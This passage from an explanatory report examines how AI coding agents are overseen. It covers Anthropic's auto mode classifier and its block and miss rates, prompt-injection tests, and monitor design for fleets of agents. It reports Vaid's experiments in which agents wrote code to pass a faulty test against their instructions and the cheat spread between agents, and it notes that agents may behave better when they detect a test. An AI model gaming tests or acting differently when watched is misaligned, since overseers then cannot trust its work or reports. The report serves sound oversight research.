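Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, using another model to grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But the analysis covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and different flagging rates could produce such a gap. Suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of them harmful, and the software flags 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones. The harmful shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though both modes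 were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for different work.

### How often auto mode blocks harmless actions

The tester study planted only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often auto mode blocks harmless ones. Anthropic's August article doesn't give that rate either. Anthropic's best published figure is from March and depends on how the check works.

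Auto mode lets Claude read files and edit project files without a check. For most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, a model called the classifier decides whether to block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence the decision. A quick first stage tends to block, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first would block. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. The second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, the same kind of trade-off as moving from the loose pump threshold to the tight one.

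Even at 0.4%, most blocks could be wrong. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the predictive value of a block is:

(0.001 × 0.83) / (0.001 × 0.83 + 0.999 × 0.004) = 17%

If one in 100 actions is dangerous, it is 68%. A false block usually causes little disruption, because Claude receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

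In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a blocked action, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, sessions of 26 actions each would produce the same figure even if every action were harmless.

Independent tests on harder cases found higher error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hid the harm inside a program the user had asked the agent to run, and paired each dangerous task with a harmless one that used the same command.

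| Test of auto mode | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's real sessions, March | 0.4% | 17% |
| Planted commands, August | Not reported | 11% |
| Unclear requests | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Harm hidden in a program | 3.9% | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm |

Neither independent test shows how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues chose cases where even a person might be unsure what the user had authorised, and tested the system months before it became the default. Wu, Chen and colleagues used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier. Their test does show that a classifier, like a person, may be unable to tell from a command alone what it will delete. The same command to clear out old build files can delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script that the command runs.

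Their own system first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, and another model then judges what the command did. Only 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 1% of the harmless ones. The copy has no network access, because deleting it couldn't bring back data the command had sent elsewhere.

### The dispute over auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the built-in starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan by version 2.1.283.

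Anthropic argues that prompts demand dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from people in the middle of other work, so the fair comparison is with how people actually answer prompts, not with how a perfectly attentive person would. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI similarly say that frequent prompts frustrate people into turning protections off or writing rules that are far too broad. They say their automatic reviewer stops for a person about 200 times less often. Developers also value the time saved. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about running three or four sessions at once and checking in only when needed.

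Anthropic also cites tests of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's effectiveness.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he objects that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and that the claims about prompt injection need more independent confirmation. For example, a malicious software package could tell the agent to download files before running its tests, and the download program could steal the user's data. He would rather keep agents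 away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had already chosen auto mode but considers a default different because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". In the survey of developers by Salerno and colleagues, 22% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

Anthropic's analysis gives a good reason to keep human approval. In most of the misses it examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Because the classifier has to infer what the user already knows they meant, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

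Auto mode is very probably safer for developers who click through most prompts. The tester study can't show whether it is also safer for careful reviewers, because Anthropic reports only the average. Both sides largely agree that people should review high-stakes actions themselves. Anthropic still recommends this for changes to live infrastructure, and a Gusto engineer who normally uses auto mode turns it off for that work and checks each action by hand.

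### Why people reject more plans than actions

Users reject plans 13 times as often as single actions, possibly because they are better able to review plans. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they wanted. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, compared with 34% because of a risky command. The first two kinds of problem can show up in a plan.

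Single actions are harder to judge, partly because the necessary information may lie outside the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Giving people something concrete to check may help. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, though these developers may already have been more careful.

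There are other explanations for the 39%. Plans may need changes far more often than commands do, so people would reject more of them even if they read both equally well. People may often reject a plan to ask for a small revision. Plans also arrive less often, and some users may ask for one because they intend to review it.

A high rejection rate does not show that people reject the right plans. Someone who rejected 39% of plans at random would look just as careful. To find out whether people reject the right ones, Anthropic would have to plant flawed plans, as it did with dangerous commands, and count how many people noticed. Even a good reviewer of plans would miss some harm. For example, a plan to clear out old build files looks equally sensible whether the project's script deletes temporary files or the source code.

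## Setting up human review of thousands of AI agents

A company with 1,000 AI agents can't have staff review everything the agents plan or do, so it has to decide where people should look. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems with limited human effort when the systems do more work, or harder work, than people can check directly. For example, some researchers have AI systems criticise one another's answers to help a person judge a question that is too hard to judge alone.

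A monitor model is an AI system that checks all of the agents' actions and blocks or flags some of them. Having people review only the flagged actions mainly solves the problem of having too many to review. It helps less with the difficulty of review, because the reviewer still has to understand an action well enough to judge it.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions a person can take. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" watches and steps in for exceptions, and someone "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. According to the paper, a person can't approve every action an agent takes during a long task. People who review flags are on the loop, like the analysts who receive alarms from a fleet of pumps.

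### 85 hours of flags a day

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents takes 200 actions a day, and 20 of the 200,000 actions are harmful. The base rate is 0.01%, a twentieth of the rate for the pumps. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful actions and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones produces 18 true flags and about 1,000 false ones. If each flag takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 85 hours a day. The table compares this monitor with one that flags only 0.01% of harmless actions, and with one that has the error rates Anthropic reported for auto mode in March.

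| | 0.5% false flags | Auto mode's rates (0.4% false, 17% missed) | 0.01% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags per day | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| False flags per day | 1,000 | 800 | 20 |
| Harmful actions missed | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictive value | 1.8% | 2.0% | 47% |
| Review time | 85 hours | 68 hours | 3 hours |
| Reviewers, at six hours each | 15 | 12 | 1 |

Reviewing all the flags from the first monitor could still be worth the money. At the earlier rate of 60 an hour, it would cost about 280 for each harmful action found, and one deleted database could cost far more. The bigger problem is keeping the reviewers' attention, because each of the 15 would see about 68 flags a day, of which roughly one would be true. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, busy students ignored most of their alarms when 10% were true, and fewer than 2% of this monitor's flags are true.

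Five minutes may also be too short. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a system that checks customers' agents, explains that an alert gives at most a category of concern, not a report of what happened. A reviewer then has to find the agent's records and compare its actions with the task. If that took 20 minutes, as in the pump example, the first monitor would need about 340 hours of review a day and the best one about 13.

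### How laboratories reduce the number of flags

Laboratories use several automated checks in a row. Auto mode's second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false blocks, but also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions the first stage had caught. If a second check did equally well on the 1,018 flags in the example, 16 true flags and 47 false ones would remain, which would take just over five hours to review. It would probably do worse, because auto mode's first stage is designed to block too much, which makes many of its mistakes easy to correct.

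OpenAI has more layers for its own internal agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated ones before people respond: probes that read signals inside the model, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. Extra layers can reduce false flags. If each of four layers cleared 90% of the harmless actions it received and passed on 95% of the harmful ones, only 0.01% of harmless actions would reach a person, which gives the 20 false flags in the table's last column. But only about 16 of the 20 harmful actions would reach a reviewer, compared with 18 for the single monitor. This assumes that the layers make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic when they all examine the same actions.

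The agent's own model can also do a first check. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe how Anthropic asks Claude, right after it responds, to assess the conversation's safety and score its priority for human review. The aim is to find users who misuse Claude, not agents that make mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't account for harm that both Claude and the classifier missed.

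### Which actions to block outright

A company can block some actions automatically, without asking a person to review them. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and leave the rest to auto mode. Auto mode also has more than 20 default block rules. According to Anthropic, these cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and skipping the checks on shared systems.

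Blocking flagged actions takes much less human time than reviewing them all. If the first monitor blocked everything it flagged, each agent would lose about one harmless action a day. If the agents found another way in 95% of cases and a person spent five minutes on each of the rest, the work would take about four hours a day instead of 85.

Industrial practice supports automatic blocking when harm is severe and develops quickly. The turbine in Hoe's example stops by itself when its oil gets too hot, and the compressor that Strobhar's engineers worried about would shut itself down. Both designs are long established, but neither example is an experiment comparing automatic stops with human review. As with Tesla's recall, one bad update could cause problems across the whole fleet. It could make the monitor wrongly stop all 1,000 agents, so the company should be able to restore the old version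 quickly.

A monitor can block only what it checks. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives fuller figures for the earlier test of auto mode with deliberately unclear requests. The agent took 253 actions, 142 of them dangerous, and auto mode let 115 of the dangerous ones through. By these figures, 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without a check, so a better classifier would not have stopped them.

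### Which actions to undo later

If the company can reverse an action, it can let the agent carry on and review the flag afterwards. Auto mode allows edits to project files because developers normally keep every earlier version. Messages, payments and data sent to another company are much harder to take back.

The longer a flagged action waits for review, the harder it gets to undo. An agent that works around the clock at 200 actions a day takes 50 more in six hours, and some of them may build on the harmful one. OpenAI warns customers that its monitor works after the fact, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent doesn't undo the action. A company running agents therefore needs its own backups and a tested way to restore them.

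Industry and medicine offer little evidence on this choice, because nobody can undo a seized bearing or a missed case of sepsis. Fleet operators depend on early warning instead, and a pump analyst may have months to deal with a worn bearing. An agent can delete a folder in under a second, so the ability to undo its actions has to provide much of the protection that early warning provides for machines.

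### Which flags should reach a person

When engineers review a plant's alarms, they ask what the operator should do when each one sounds. When a monitor flags an agent's action, the company can ask what information a person has that the monitor lacks. In one incident at Anthropic, a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the list of running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A reviewer in a central office couldn't have told whether it was the right job, but the user could.

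Flags about what an instruction meant should go to the person who set the task, though that person also wants the task finished and may approve too readily. Flags about harm to other people or to shared systems should go to a reviewer who gains nothing from approval. Vorwerck describes a narrower rule at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, where an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

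Sorting flags by whether the action is reversible would reduce the work a good deal. Suppose 10% of the false flags and half of the true ones concern actions that the company can't undo. The company would hold those 109 actions until a person had reviewed them, which would take two reviewers a total of about nine hours a day. The remaining 909 flags could go to a second automated check, and people would review the ones it couldn't settle.

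Experience from process plants supports removing alarms that require no action and ranking the rest. The hospital evidence is weaker, because it is unclear whether staff catch more of the important problems when there are fewer alarms. However, nurses responded fastest to alarms for dangerous heart rhythms, which suggests that people can use a good indication of urgency.

### How many flags to give each reviewer

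A reviewer who works six hours a day and spends five minutes on each flag can check 72 flags a day. If the company had only one reviewer, who checked a random sample of the first monitor's flags, that person would see one or two of the 18 true ones. Reviewing the highest-scoring flags first would find more, as it does for the pump analysts.

The industrial evidence supports counting minutes of work instead of flags. It doesn't show that 72 is a safe number, because the control room experiments used alarms that people could handle quickly.

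Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how sending people more flags could make a system less safe. The simulation has 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the reviewer's chance of judging correctly falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer received only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% did. Turan assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows only that there can be a best number of flags to send, not what that number is for real reviewers.

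The number of agents can also grow faster than the number of reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and notes that it can exist long before a failure reveals it. The company could watch for it by recording how long flags wait for review and how much time reviewers spend on each one.

### What to check when the monitor raises no flag

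A monitor's false flags are easy to count because a person sees every one, but its misses are much harder to find. About 199,000 actions a day produce no flag, and only two of them are harmful. If reviewers checked 50 of these unflagged actions at random every day, they would find a harmful one about once every five and a half years. Even if the monitor stopped working altogether, the random checks would take about 200 days on average to find the first harmful action.

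*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling unflagged cases and ensuring the sample covers the types of case where the monitor is likely to fail. For this company, those could include actions just below the threshold, commands that run other programs, and anything new since the last update. Inspecting pumps with readings just below the alarm threshold is a similar check.

A slower, more capable model can check a much larger sample than people can. If it rechecked 20,000 unflagged actions a day, the sample would contain a missed harmful action about once every five days. But with a false-flag rate of 0.5%, it would give the reviewers 100 more false flags a day.

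Some searches are too large for human reviewers. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the search identified four cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. At five minutes per transcript, people would have needed about 40 million hours. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so the problem came from a shared source, as when several pumps give false alarms because they use the same faulty sensor.

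Evidence from airports supports adding planted tests to these samples, for both the monitor and the reviewers. The company can test the monitor in bulk by replaying hundreds of recorded harmful actions in an hour, but it can't test reviewers that way because they need rest and would soon recognise repeated cases.

### Where agents differ from machines

The pump comparison works well for base rates and workload, which depend only on the numbers, but less well for anything that depends on how the supervised system behaves. Unlike a pump, an agent may behave better when it detects a test, so the company can't assume that test results describe ordinary work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

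An agent can also give a convincing reason for a harmful action, so Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on a set of dangerous actions. OpenAI's monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Reasoning can reveal a harmful aim behind an ordinary-looking action, but a check on actions alone still works if the agent conceals its aim.

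The analysts in Anthropic's trial followed an agent's arguments without noticing how much the arguments had influenced them. To limit this influence, a human reviewer could look at the user's request and the agent's action and record a decision before reading the agent's explanation. Nobody appears to have tested this order for agent flags, but it follows the method that reduced overreliance in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

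It is often unclear whether an agent's action was harmful. A site crew can open a pump and see a worn bearing, but deleting old files may be helpful or harmful depending on what the user wanted. OpenAI says a flag means only that somebody should review the agent's actions, and doesn't establish that the agent went against its instructions. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers and label the 125 actions in each role. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this.

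Such disagreements can change the results a great deal. If 100 of the first monitor's 1,000 false flags were borderline cases, a strict reviewer would put its predictive value at 12% and a lenient one at 1.8%. Before comparing two monitors, the company should have several people judge the same flags and decide how to count the borderline ones. Misses are also hard to count. When AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests of AI models, it estimated the misses from examples people had found by hand, and it treats the number of cheating attempts detected as a minimum.

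Finally, AI companies replace their models within months, while a pump may run for decades. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a monitor calibrated last quarter may look the same to its users but send them different cases. At one planted test per working day, the company would need about three months to show that its reviewers miss fewer than 5% of the tests, and by then the agents may run on a new model that makes different mistakes. Reviewers also have less time to learn how an agent behaves than railway technicians have to learn the history of a set of points. The company should repeat its tests on the monitor at every model change, and record which version of the agent and the monitor produced each flag.

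### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can learn bad habits from one another, whereas a worn bearing in one pump doesn't cause wear in other pumps. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and failed correct code. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

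When agents based on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' earlier work and varied its contents. Of the agents based on another OpenAI model, 9% cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% cheated when it contained one. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they could see an accepted cheat.

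A monitor can catch nearly all cheating without stopping it from spreading to other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly every cheat carried the label "rejected".

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated was 12% after three rounds.

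For the company with 1,000 agents, this means the current rate of 20 harmful actions a day may not predict tomorrow's. Suppose a forbidden shortcut spreads to 300 agents and each uses it once a day. If the monitor recognises the shortcut as well as it does other harm, true flags will jump from 18 to 288, and the reviewers will soon notice. If it doesn't recognise the shortcut, flags will stay the same while misses rise from 2 to 302.

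The company can reduce the risk by removing rejected work from the records that agents share, and by posting a warning that names the problem. In a smaller test by Vaid, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Starting a fresh agent may also help. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%.

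These results come from a single kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. They don't show how often such a cheat would arise and spread in a working company. Even so, they are a good reason to group flags by team and shared files, and to investigate several similar flags together as a single cheat that may have spread.

### Whether oversight wears out the reviewers

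Better monitors and shorter lists may not be enough if supervising agents makes people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is happening. People who use agents have to supervise them while doing their own job, with more material than they can read. They start to approve requests out of habit, and they gradually lose their knowledge of the work and the skills to spot a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to companies designing agents for speed and completed tasks, with the reviewer's needs as an afterthought.

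Mitchell and colleagues also describe a way the problem could reinforce itself, though they present it as a risk and have not measured it. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the models will learn to produce more output like that. Approvals would then rise while the quality of review fell.

Much of their evidence comes from aviation, medicine and other uses of AI. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* expresses the same reservation about applying Bainbridge's work on industrial operators to software agents, calling the application "analogical rather than measured". The argument is still plausible, because doctors in Poland found fewer growths when working without AI after their clinics introduced it than they had before.

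Mitchell and colleagues want agents to finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that a person can judge related actions at once. They suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or more training. They also recommend auditing past decisions, rotating staff and having people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Planted errors and rotation have some experimental support from airports and flight simulators, but batch review of agents' work has little so far. Mitchell and colleagues warn that timing reviews is a form of workplace surveillance and can distort behaviour. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave each flag open for longer.

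An obvious reply is that AI reviewers do not tire. Auto mode caught planted commands at the same rate regardless of how many prompts came before, and Vaid's AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. At 200,000 actions a day, the only realistic option is to have AI do most of the checking. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, since they propose automated checks before human review and "guardian agents" that watch for signs of fatigue.

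But a monitor that never tires can make the same mistake every time. Suppose a person reviews five harmful actions of a kind they miss 60% of the time. If the misses are independent, the person has a 92% chance of catching at least one, and can then warn the company about the rest. A monitor that can't recognise that kind of action will miss all five and any that follow. A second monitor built on a different model may catch some of them. People are most useful for investigating cases where the two monitors disagree, and complaints and damage that neither one flagged.
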